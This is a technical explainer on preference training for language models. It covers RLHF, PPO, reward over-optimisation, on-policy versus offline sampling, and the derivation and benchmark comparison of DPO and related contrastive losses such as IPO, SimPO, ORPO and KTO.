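# Contrastive preference objectives and on-policy sampling in language model training

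## What preference training is and what can vary in it

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model, in which developers adjust the model using judgements that one response is better than another. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers first used it on simulated robots and Atari games, later on text summarisation, and by 2022 on general-purpose assistants. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a simpler alternative introduced in 2023, trains the model on a stored set of judgements with a single loss function. The two approaches differ in several respects at once. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, described practitioners as unsure whether they needed reinforcement learning and whether they had to collect preference data on responses from the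 model being trained.

### From next-token prediction to a reward model

A language model writes one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens written so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response $y$ of $T$ tokens is the product of these:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)\cdot\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x,y_1)\cdots\pi_\theta(y_T\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{T-1})$$

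Here $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the response, and $\theta$ is the model's adjustable parameters. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, map this onto reinforcement learning, with the text so far as the state, the next token as the action and the full response as the trajectory. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, so in this literature "the policy" means the language model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

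Pretraining adjusts $\theta$ so that the token that came next in a large body of text becomes more probable. Predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions, as Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models. The first remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which people write good responses to a set of prompts and training continues on those responses with the same next-token rule. InstructGPT's SFT set had about 13,000 training prompts.

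Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) noted in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that the likelihood objective used in SFT does not distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from unimportant ones, such as the wrong choice among synonyms. It also pushes the model to put probability on every demonstration, including poor ones.

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one labelled chosen ($y_w$, for "win") and the other rejected ($y_l$, for "lose"). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) notes that people can often compare two responses more easily than they can write an expert one. The InstructGPT labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. These labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so the labels are noisy.

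To turn such comparisons into a training signal, most methods assume the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden numerical reward and that the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. If two responses $y$ and $y'$ to the same prompt have rewards $r$ and $r'$, the probability that a person prefers $y$ is

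$$P(y\succ y')=\frac{e^{r}}{e^{r}+e^{r'}}=\sigma(r-r')$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73% and a gap of 3 about 95%. Adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt changes nothing. The assumption is a substantive one, since a single score per response cannot represent preferences that run in a circle, and some later methods do without it; *Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024), for instance, assumes no particular structure.

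A reward model is a separate network that estimates the hidden reward. Developers usually take the SFT model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and train it on preference pairs to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

A pair of responses that the reward model scores equally contributes $\log 2$, about 0.69, to this loss. The contribution shrinks towards zero as the chosen response's score rises above the rejected one's, and grows as it falls below. Reward models never fit people's choices perfectly. When Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into groups, reward models predicted the choices of labellers whose data they were trained on with 72% accuracy, and those of the other labellers with about 70%.

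### The training goal, and how REINFORCE and PPO pursue it

With a reward model in hand, the natural goal is a policy whose responses score highly. The standard objective adds a brake:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy, usually of the SFT model. The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy moves away from the reference model. In practice, developers subtract $\beta$ times this log-ratio from the reward of each response, so a response that is ten times as likely under the policy as under the reference model loses $2.3\beta$ of reward.

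Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the KL penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the responses close to those the reward model was trained on.

The expectation runs over responses that the policy itself produces, and the optimiser cannot differentiate through the discrete choice of tokens. REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992, gets round this by trial and error. The trainer draws a batch of prompts, samples a response to each from the current policy, scores the responses with the reward model, and normalises the scores, for instance by subtracting the batch average. The update is then

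$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\;\mathbb{E}\big[\bar r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\bar r$ the normalised score. A response that scored above average has a positive multiplier and becomes more probable. One that scored below average has a negative multiplier, and the update pushes its probability down. This second effect is the negative gradient. SFT has nothing like it, because every example in an SFT dataset gets a positive weight. After one update REINFORCE discards the responses and samples new ones.

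Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, makes several updates from each batch of samples. After the first update, the policy differs from the one that generated the responses, so PPO tracks the ratio of each token's current probability to its probability when the batch was sampled. Once that ratio moves outside a set range in the direction that increases expected reward, the token stops contributing to the update. PPO also trains a value function, a network that predicts the reward, so that it can reinforce responses that score better than predicted. This training takes a lot of compute. Stiennon and colleagues used roughly 320 GPU-days to fine-tune a model with 6.7 billion parameters.

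### Over-optimisation and the KL budget

A reward model stands in for human judgement, and a policy trained against it for long enough will find responses that score well without being good. Stiennon and colleagues trained summarisation policies with KL penalties of different strengths and asked people to compare the results with reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, people preferred the summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were anti-correlated with human preferences.

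Human labels are too costly for mapping such a curve in detail, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the humans with a large "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 synthetic comparisons, smaller proxy reward models (from 3 million to 3 billion parameters) learned from these labels, and the policy optimised a proxy while the researchers recorded the gold score. They did this with PPO and with best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses from an unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, they found that the gold score followed

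$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

with fitted constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that differ between the two methods (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty weight above). Both curves rise, reach a peak and turn down; the best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$. The point past which a higher score on the training signal goes with worse results on the true goal is where over-optimisation begins. Larger proxies and more comparison data led to better gold scores. A heavier KL penalty did not, in their set-up: it acted like stopping the run early, although they warned that this result might depend on their hyperparameters.

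Overoptimization also occurs in methods that don't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve describing overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score.

These curves make it harder to compare two training methods. If one policy has a KL divergence of 5 from the reference model and another has 50, the first policy's score may still be rising while the second's is already past its peak, and a comparison of their final scores would mostly reflect when each run stopped. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, therefore treat KL divergence as a budget. They evaluate many checkpoints and compare the methods' performance at the same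 KL divergence from the SFT model.

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning reaches a far larger KL than best-of-$n$ for the same amount of optimisation, and concluded that KL should not be used to compare the amount of optimisation between different algorithms. A policy can change in ways that do not affect its reward, and a small, targeted change can alter its behaviour a great deal. This matters less when two runs use the same loss and differ only in the source of their responses, as in the main comparison of Tang and colleagues, but the source may also affect how far KL rises for the same amount of optimisation. The height of each method's peak is a useful second measure because it does not depend on the KL scale.

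### Offline and online, off-policy and on-policy

"Offline" and "off-policy" mean different things, though writers on preference training often use them interchangeably. Offline training uses a dataset fixed before training starts, while online training keeps generating and labelling new responses. Whether a response is on-policy depends on which model wrote it. An on-policy response comes from the current policy, and a response from an earlier copy is more off-policy the older that copy is. Responses from people or other models are also off-policy. Zhao and colleagues make the distinction between offline and off-policy explicit, and organise their survey by where the responses come from.

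Iterative training shows that online training is not always on-policy. *BPO* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a loop with $T$ training steps and $F$ annotation phases. At the start of each phase, the current policy generates a batch of responses, a labeller turns them into preference pairs, and the policy trains on them until the next phase. With $F=1$ the training is offline. With $F=T$ every step uses new responses, so the training is on-policy. Anything in between is online but not fully on-policy. One of the paper's summarisation runs lasted 625 steps, so with $F=2$ the second batch arrives around step 312. Just before that, the policy is learning from responses generated by a copy of itself some 300 updates old. The run is online, but nearly all of its updates are off-policy. Conversely, the first update of an offline run is on-policy if the SFT model generated the responses in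 the stored pairs and training starts from that same model.

Researchers use "online" and "offline" more loosely than these definitions suggest. Stiennon and colleagues called their procedure "offline" because they sent comparisons to labellers in large batches, even though PPO sampled new summaries throughout. According to *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024), the field has no agreed definition of the terms, and some researchers class RLHF with a frozen reward model as offline because they think a frozen model cannot stand in for a live environment. Tajwar and colleagues also describe PPO with a learned reward model as a form of offline reinforcement learning, since its scores derive from stored human labels. The least confusing usage is to call a run online if it keeps collecting and labelling new responses, whether the labeller is a person or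 a frozen reward model.

### The parts of the training loop

An experimenter can change at least five settings in a preference-training run, the most visible of which is the loss. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a method called online AI feedback, in which the current model writes two responses and a second language model picks the better one. The update can then use the DPO loss or either of two other contrastive losses, IPO and SLiC, while the rest of the loop stays the same.

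The source of the responses is a separate choice. They may come from people, the SFT model, other models or the current policy. Tang and colleagues turn an offline algorithm into an online one by changing only the source. The labeller can be a person, a reward model or a prompted language model.

The reference model can also change during training. Xu and colleagues replace it at each annotation phase with the copy of the policy that generated the latest responses. The last setting is the refresh rate, the number of updates between batches of responses. A run that also retrains its reward model has a second refresh rate for that model. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) varies this second rate by changing the number of PPO updates between retrainings.

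Experimenters can set these parts separately, but their effects interact. The same 2025 paper reports that measuring KL divergence from the previous iteration's policy, instead of the initial policy, weakens the penalty. A study that makes this change to the reference model therefore also weakens the penalty, unless it adjusts $\beta$ to compensate.

Tajwar and colleagues sort the common methods by three properties. A method uses on-policy sampling if it draws new responses from the policy during training. It has sample reuse if it makes more than one update on the same sampled response, which applies only to methods that sample. It has a negative gradient if it explicitly pushes down the probability of some responses.

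| Method | On-policy sampling | Sample reuse | Negative gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | yes | yes | yes |
| REINFORCE | yes | no | yes |
| DPO, IPO and variants | no | not applicable | yes |
| Pref-FT, Binary FeedMe | no | not applicable | no |
| Offline reward-weighted regression, offline best-of-N | no | not applicable | no |
| ReST, reward-weighted regression, online best-of-N | yes | yes | no |

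The last three rows are forms of supervised learning. Pref-FT and Binary FeedMe fine-tune on the preferred responses and ignore the rejected ones. Best-of-N, when used for training, fine-tunes on the highest-scoring of N responses. ReST similarly fine-tunes on a filtered batch, then samples again. Reward-weighted regression fine-tunes on every response, with a weight that grows exponentially with its reward.

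In the table, "yes" for on-policy sampling includes methods such as ReST that take many updates before sampling again, so much of their training is off-policy by the stricter definition. The "no" for DPO describes how people usually run it, but online AI feedback applies the same loss to new responses.

PPO and DPO share the negative gradient but differ in sampling. They also differ in their use of a separate reward model, which the table does not show. Rafailov and colleagues designed DPO to train without a separate reward model and without generating responses during training. It is hard to separate the effects of these two changes by running PPO without sampling, because, as Tang and colleagues note, PPO uses on-policy samples by design and it is unclear how to optimise its loss offline. If a PPO-trained model performs better or worse than a DPO-trained one, that result alone therefore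 does not show whether the reward model or the sampling is responsible.

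## How DPO and the other contrastive losses work

DPO turns the KL-penalized RLHF objective into a loss that needs only stored preference pairs. Most later contrastive losses keep DPO's form and change one part of it, such as the shape of the loss curve or the score it gives each response.

### From the RLHF goal to a loss on pairs

Suppose first that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a known reward $r(x,y)$. Dividing the RLHF objective for that prompt by $\beta$ and writing out both averages gives

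$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\pi(y\mid x)}$$

The numerator inside the logarithm is almost a probability distribution over responses, except that it does not sum to 1. Dividing it by its sum, $Z(x)$, fixes that:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

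The objective then equals $\log Z(x)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, where the first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions agree, so $\pi^*$ is the single best policy. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) gives the full standard proof.

The best policy is therefore the reference model with each response reweighted by its reward. With $\beta=0.1$, if one response's reward is 0.2 higher than another's, the ratio of its probability to the other's is $e^{2}\approx 7.4$ times what it was under the reference model. With a smaller $\beta$, the same difference in reward increases this ratio more.

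This formula is of little direct use, because $Z(x)$ sums over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are $10^{500}$ responses of 100 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues got round the problem by solving the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The rewards of both responses in a pair contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, so it cancels from the difference that the Bradley–Terry model uses. Write $\Delta_w$ for the log-ratio of the chosen response, $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)\big)$, and $\Delta_l$ for that of the rejected one. Putting the trained policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of the unknown optimum and maximising the probability of the observed labels gives the DPO loss:

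$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\Delta_w-\beta\Delta_l\big)\big]$$

The DPO loss is the loss used to train reward models, with the implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, in place of the score from a separate network. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that DPO still involves reward modelling, since the log-ratio serves as the reward model, and still depends on the quality and coverage of the preference data.

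The substitution does not restrict which preferences the model can represent. Two reward functions whose difference depends only on the prompt imply the same preferences and the same best policy. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, every group of such equivalent rewards includes one with the log-ratio form. Azar and colleagues added that DPO and RLHF have the same optimum even if people's preferences do not follow the Bradley–Terry model, provided that a best-fitting Bradley–Terry reward with finite values exists.

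These results describe the optimum but leave open how training on a finite dataset reaches it. In the procedure Rafailov and colleagues outlined, the reference model generates both responses in each pair, and people then label them. When the stored responses came from a model that was unavailable, they first fine-tuned a reference model on the chosen responses to reduce its mismatch with the data.

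### What one update does

The gradient of the loss for a single pair is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\beta\,\sigma\big(\beta\Delta_l-\beta\Delta_w\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

Gradient descent moves the parameters against this gradient, so the first term in the square brackets raises the probability of the chosen response, as SFT would. The second term is the negative gradient on the rejected response. The factor $\sigma(\beta\Delta_l-\beta\Delta_w)$ is a weight between 0 and 1, close to 1 when the implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly by a wide margin and close to 0 when it ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues reported that a version without this weight can make the language model degenerate.

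The table works through some values with $\beta=0.1$, where the scaled margin is $\beta(\Delta_w-\Delta_l)$.

| Chosen log-ratio $\Delta_w$ | Rejected log-ratio $\Delta_l$ | Scaled margin | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| +5 | −15 | 2 | 0.127 | 0.12 |
| −15 | +5 | −2 | 2.127 | 0.88 |
| −5 | −25 | 2 | 0.127 | 0.12 |

Training starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so both log-ratios are 0, and every pair has a loss of $\log 2\approx 0.693$ and a weight of 0.5. In the second row, the chosen response has become $e^5\approx 148$ times as probable as before, and the rejected one about 3.3 million times less probable. These factors apply to whole responses. For a response of 200 tokens, a log-ratio of −15 means that each token is on average about 7% less probable. The pair's loss is now 0.127, and its weight has fallen to 0.12, so it has much less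 influence on later updates. The third row swaps the two log-ratios, which makes the weight about seven times as large as in the second row.

The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios, so the second and fourth rows have the same loss and weight even though the chosen response has become more probable in one and less probable in the other. DPO training can in fact lower the probability of chosen responses.

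### Changing the curve: IPO, SLiC-HF and the general family

DPO's loss falls towards zero as the margin grows but never reaches it, so widening the margin always reduces the loss a little more. Azar and colleagues showed how this can make the KL penalty ineffective. If people always prefer $y$ to $y'$, the Bradley–Terry model can match that certainty only with an infinite difference in reward. The best policy then gives $y'$ a probability of zero, for any value of $\beta$.

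Real preferences are rarely so uniform, but a dataset can make them look that way. If 80% of people prefer $y$ but the dataset holds only one label for the pair, the observed preference is 100% one way or the other. Azar and colleagues argued that RLHF suffers less from this than DPO does, because RLHF trains a separate reward model that underfits the labels in practice, which keeps the rewards finite.

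Their remedy, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), changes the goal. The policy maximises the probability that people prefer its responses to those of the model that generated the data, minus a KL penalty with strength $\tau$. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the pull away from the reference model stays finite. Rearranging the optimum as in DPO turns the goal into a regression. Each stored pair enters twice, once in its labelled order with a target of $1/\tau$ for the difference between the log-ratios, and once reversed with a target of 0. Up to a constant, the two squared errors combine into one:

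$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\left(\Delta_w-\Delta_l-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $\tau$ has the same role as DPO's $\beta$. With $\tau=0.1$, the target difference is 5. In the second row of the table above, the difference is already 20, so IPO would narrow it, while DPO would keep widening it slowly.

When there are only two possible responses, the reference model is uniform, and the same response is always preferred, DPO's best policy always gives the preferred response. IPO's gives it with probability $\sigma(1/2\tau)$, which is 62% for $\tau=1$ and 99.3% for $\tau=0.1$. Azar and colleagues also trained small policies over three options on three comparisons, for 18,000 steps and with ten random seeds per setting. DPO converged on a single option at every value of $\tau$ they tried, while IPO stayed near the uniform reference policy when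 $\tau$ was large. These were toy problems, and Azar and colleagues left tests on language models to future work.

A hinge loss also stops the margin from growing without limit. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, adapted an earlier method called sequence likelihood calibration to human preferences. The loss for one pair is

$$\max\big(0,\;\delta-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)+\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

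Once the chosen response's log-probability exceeds the rejected one's by $\delta$, the first term and its gradient are zero. The second term is an SFT loss with weight $\lambda$, which limits how far the policy moves. According to *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, $\delta$ can be a constant or vary with the prompt. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues reported that the method also worked with feedback collected for a different model, so it is an early example of learning from off-policy preference pairs.

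*Generalized Preference Optimization* brings these losses into one family. Telling the chosen response from the rejected one is a binary classification problem, for which statisticians have long used many different loss curves. Any such curve $f$ gives a preference loss when applied to the scaled margin:

$$\mathcal{L}_f(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[f(m)\big],\qquad m=\beta(\Delta_w-\Delta_l)$$

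The curve must slope downwards at $m=0$, so that training starts by favouring the chosen response. The logistic curve gives DPO, the hinge gives SLiC (here with log-ratios and without the SFT term), and a squared curve gives IPO. Curves from other classification methods, such as AdaBoost's exponential loss, give losses that were new to preference training at the time.

The slope of $f$ determines how strongly a pair affects the policy update. The update widens the margin when the slope is negative and narrows it when the slope is positive.

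| Loss | $f(m)$ | Slope at $m=-2$ | Slope at $m=0$ | Slope at $m=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\log(1+e^{-m})$ | −0.88 | −0.50 | −0.12 |
| SLiC | $\max(0,1-m)$ | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| IPO | $(m-\tfrac12)^2$ | −5 | −1 | +3 |

The IPO row follows Azar and colleagues, but sets $\beta=\tau$ and omits a constant factor. *Generalized Preference Optimization* uses $(m-1)^2$ instead, which is the same loss if its $\beta$ is twice Azar and colleagues' $\tau$.

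The three curves regularise the policy to different degrees at the same $\beta$. They also share a limitation that affects the choice between stored and fresh responses. When the policy is still close to the reference model, any smooth $f$ is approximately a linear term plus a squared term. The linear term favours chosen responses, and the squared term penalises departures from the reference model, but only on responses in the dataset. The gradient of the true KL penalty has the same squared form but averages over responses drawn from the current policy.

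Azar and colleagues give an extreme example of this difference. Suppose the reference model gives equal probability to three responses, and the dataset compares only the first two. The loss then depends on the ratio between the probabilities of those two but doesn't constrain the probability of the third. If a ratio of two to one minimizes the loss, the policy (60%, 30%, 10%) has the same loss as (6%, 3%, 91%), even though the second policy nearly always gives a response that nobody has judged. Their example uses the IPO loss, but the same reasoning applies to DPO because its loss also depends only on ratios. A KL penalty computed on the policy's own responses would distinguish the two policies.

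Language model training starts from the reference model, which makes such an outcome less likely. In the summarisation runs of *Generalized Preference Optimization*, the squared penalty on stored responses and the true KL divergence rose together when $\beta$ was large. When $\beta$ was small, the policy moved further from the reference model, and the penalty and the divergence were less closely related.

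### Changing the score or the labels: SimPO, ORPO and KTO

DPO scores a response by how much its probability has changed since the start of training, but the model generates text according to its current probabilities. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −130 and the rejected one −100. After the changes of +5 and −15 from the earlier example, these become −125 and −115. By DPO's measure, the pair is well learned, yet the rejected response is still about 22,000 times as probable as the chosen one. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) found that after DPO training, the chosen response had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of the training pairs.

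Their loss, Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO), uses that average directly as the score:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right)\right]$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response and $\gamma$ is a target margin. The loss divides by length because a long response has a low total log-probability just from having more tokens. Without the division, when the chosen response is the longer one, the model has to inflate the probability of long text to rank the pair correctly. When Meng and colleagues removed the division, the model's responses became longer and worse.

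The SimPO paper recommends a $\beta$ between 2 and 2.5 and a $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 1.5. With $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=0.5$, average log-probabilities of −0.8 for the chosen response and −1.0 for the rejected one give $2\times0.2-0.5=-0.1$ and a loss of 0.744. The ranking is correct, but the scaled gap of 0.4 is smaller than the margin $\gamma$, so the pair still gets a weight of more than one half.

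SimPO needs no reference model, which saves memory and computation, but it also has no explicit penalty for moving away from the starting model. Meng and colleagues relied on a small learning rate and varied training data to prevent damage to the model, and they measured a low KL divergence from the starting model.

Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO) drops both the reference model and the separate SFT stage. Hong, Lee and Thorne proposed it in *ORPO* (2024) as a way to go from a pretrained model to a preference-trained one in a single run. Let $p$ be the exponential of a response's average log-probability per token, which is a typical probability for one of its tokens. The loss for a pair is then

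$$-\log p_w-\lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{p_w}{1-p_w}-\log\frac{p_l}{1-p_l}\right)$$

The first term of ORPO's loss is length-normalised SFT on the chosen response. The second compares the odds of the chosen and rejected responses. If $p_w=0.5$ and $p_l=0.4$, the odds are 1 and 0.67, their ratio is 1.5, and the second term is 0.51 before it is multiplied by its weight $\lambda$. Equal odds would give 0.693, as in DPO. Hong and colleagues reported that ORPO's win rate against DPO, judged by a reward model, grew with model size.

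KTO, which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in *KTO* (2024), changes the data requirement. It needs only single responses labelled desirable or undesirable, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down from a user. The method takes its form from prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. Writing $\hat r$ for DPO's implicit reward, the loss is

$$-\lambda_w\,\sigma(\hat r-z)\ \text{ for a desirable response},\qquad -\lambda_l\,\sigma(z-\hat r)\ \text{ for an undesirable one}$$

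The reference point $z$ is $\beta$ times the policy's average KL divergence from the reference model, and $\lambda_w$ and $\lambda_l$ weight the two kinds of label. Meng and colleagues print the second term with a plus sign, but minimising that version would make undesirable responses more probable. The minus sign matches the purpose given in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026), to raise the likelihood of desirable examples and lower that of undesirable ones.

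KTO's loss is not a function of a pairwise margin, because it compares each response with $z$ instead of with a partner. It also weights examples differently from DPO. The slope of $\sigma$ is steepest at zero and flattens in both directions, so a response that the model scores very wrongly has little effect on KTO's update, whereas DPO gives a badly misranked pair almost full weight.

### How much the choice of loss matters after tuning

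Each new loss did well in the experiments that introduced it, but the best $\beta$ differs between losses, so a comparison can depend on how thoroughly the experimenters tuned it. *Generalized Preference Optimization* compares six losses by training summarisation models over a wide range of $\beta$ values and judging the results with an 11-billion-parameter preference model. The win rates peaked at similar heights and similar KL divergences for all six losses. The squared losses peaked at a $\beta$ of about 1 and most of the others at about 10, so a comparison at one fixed $\beta$ would have shown differences that tuning removes.

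Meng and colleagues reported larger differences when they compared SimPO with eight other preference losses on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They evaluated the models mainly on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, where a GPT-4 model compares the trained model's responses with a fixed baseline model's. AlpacaEval 2 also has a length-controlled score that corrects for the judge's preference for longer answers. SimPO beat DPO by up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and up to 7.5 on Arena-Hard.

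Meng and colleagues measured the 6.4-point gain on a Mistral model that they first fine-tuned on UltraChat conversations and then trained on stored preference pairs from UltraFeedback. The length-controlled win rates were 8.4% after SFT alone, 10.9% for SLiC-HF, 11.8% for IPO, 13.1% for KTO, 14.7% for ORPO, 15.1% for DPO and 21.5% for SimPO. On MT-Bench, where a judge rates answers from 1 to 10, DPO and SimPO scored within 0.1 of each other. Meng and colleagues noted that hyperparameter tuning was crucial for every method.

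Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, ran a more uniform comparison of eight losses, starting from the same SFT model and training on the same stored pairs each time. For most losses they tried at least six values of $\beta$ and up to four learning rates, and the whole study took about 651 GPU-days. They changed ORPO to fit this set-up by dropping its SFT term, running SFT as a separate stage first and adding a $\beta$.

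Of the eight losses, DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise, meaning they depend on the difference between the chosen and rejected responses' scores. The other four, APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT, are pointwise. They push the chosen response's score up and the rejected one's down regardless of the gap between them. The table gives a 3B Llama model's win rates on summaries of Reddit posts, judged by GPT-4o on 500 examples, and Arena-Hard win rates for an 8B Llama model trained on UltraFeedback.

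| Loss | Type | Summaries, 3B (%) | Arena-Hard, 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 35.6 | 2.6 |
| DPO | pairwise | 91.2 | 19.0 |
| IPO | pairwise | 91.4 | 19.1 |
| SimPO | pairwise | 91.6 | 21.5 |
| ORPO | pairwise | 90.2 | 20.9 |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 92.6 | 17.3 |
| NCA | pointwise | 91.8 | 15.1 |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 91.4 | 15.2 |
| ASFT | pointwise | 87.2 | 13.5 |

On summaries, every loss raised the win rate by more than 50 points over SFT, and seven of the eight finished within 2.4 points of one another. On Arena-Hard, every pairwise loss beat every pointwise one. Of the 70 ways to split eight methods into two groups of four, the split into pairwise and pointwise gives the largest difference, so the $p$-value is 0.014. Within the pairwise group, SimPO beat DPO by 2.5 points, but their confidence intervals overlapped.

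Gorbatovski and colleagues concluded that, after tuning, all methods perform similarly to DPO or worse. Their Arena-Hard results do not quite support this, since SimPO and ORPO scored slightly higher than DPO. In the 8B runs, SimPO was also tuned over a narrower search than the other methods, with a single learning rate and a fixed ratio of $\gamma$ to $\beta$, so its result there may understate how well it can perform.

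Their experiments with Mistral 7B are the most direct test of SimPO's claimed advantage, because they used the same base model and the same two datasets as Meng and colleagues. SimPO again had the best Arena-Hard score, but IPO had the best length-controlled score on AlpacaEval 2, where it had trailed SimPO by almost 10 points in the earlier study. Such a large reversal suggests that much of the original gap came from hyperparameters and other training details.

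Other changes to the training procedure had larger effects than switching between pairwise losses. ORPO in its original single-stage form reached a length-controlled win rate of 14.8% on the 8B model with UltraFeedback. With a separate SFT stage and no SFT term in the loss, it reached 24.1%, against 23.4% for DPO. Tuning $\beta$ instead of leaving it at 1 raised the summarisation win rate by 7.0 points for ORPO and by 43.4 for ASFT. The best $\beta$ for DPO was 0.05 for summaries and 0.003 for the 8B model on UltraFeedback. A pair whose log-ratios differ by 20 still has a weight of 0.485 when $\beta$ is 0.003, compared with about 0.12 when $\beta$ is 0.1, so DPO keeps widening the difference for much longer with the smaller value.

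Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pairwise losses have an advantage because pointwise losses use some of the model's capacity to raise or lower the scores of all responses to a prompt together, which doesn't change their ranking. The difference should appear mainly on tasks of moderate difficulty, since the model has spare capacity on easy tasks and neither type of loss can do much on very hard ones. This fits their results, including the mixed ones for a 3B model on UltraFeedback. They supported the idea with small controlled experiments, but it remains a hypothesis, and they caution that their conclusions may not carry over to online training. KTO, which also scores each response separately, was not among the eight losses.

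*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) suggests that the ranking can depend on model size. At 3B parameters, plain SFT scored 18.4%, KTO 15.3%, DPO 14.4% and SimPO 6.9%, which was below the model's score before any of this training. At 7B, the order reversed on the same test, with SimPO at 85.8%, DPO at 83.9%, IPO at 81.4%, KTO at 80.2% and SFT at 76.4%.

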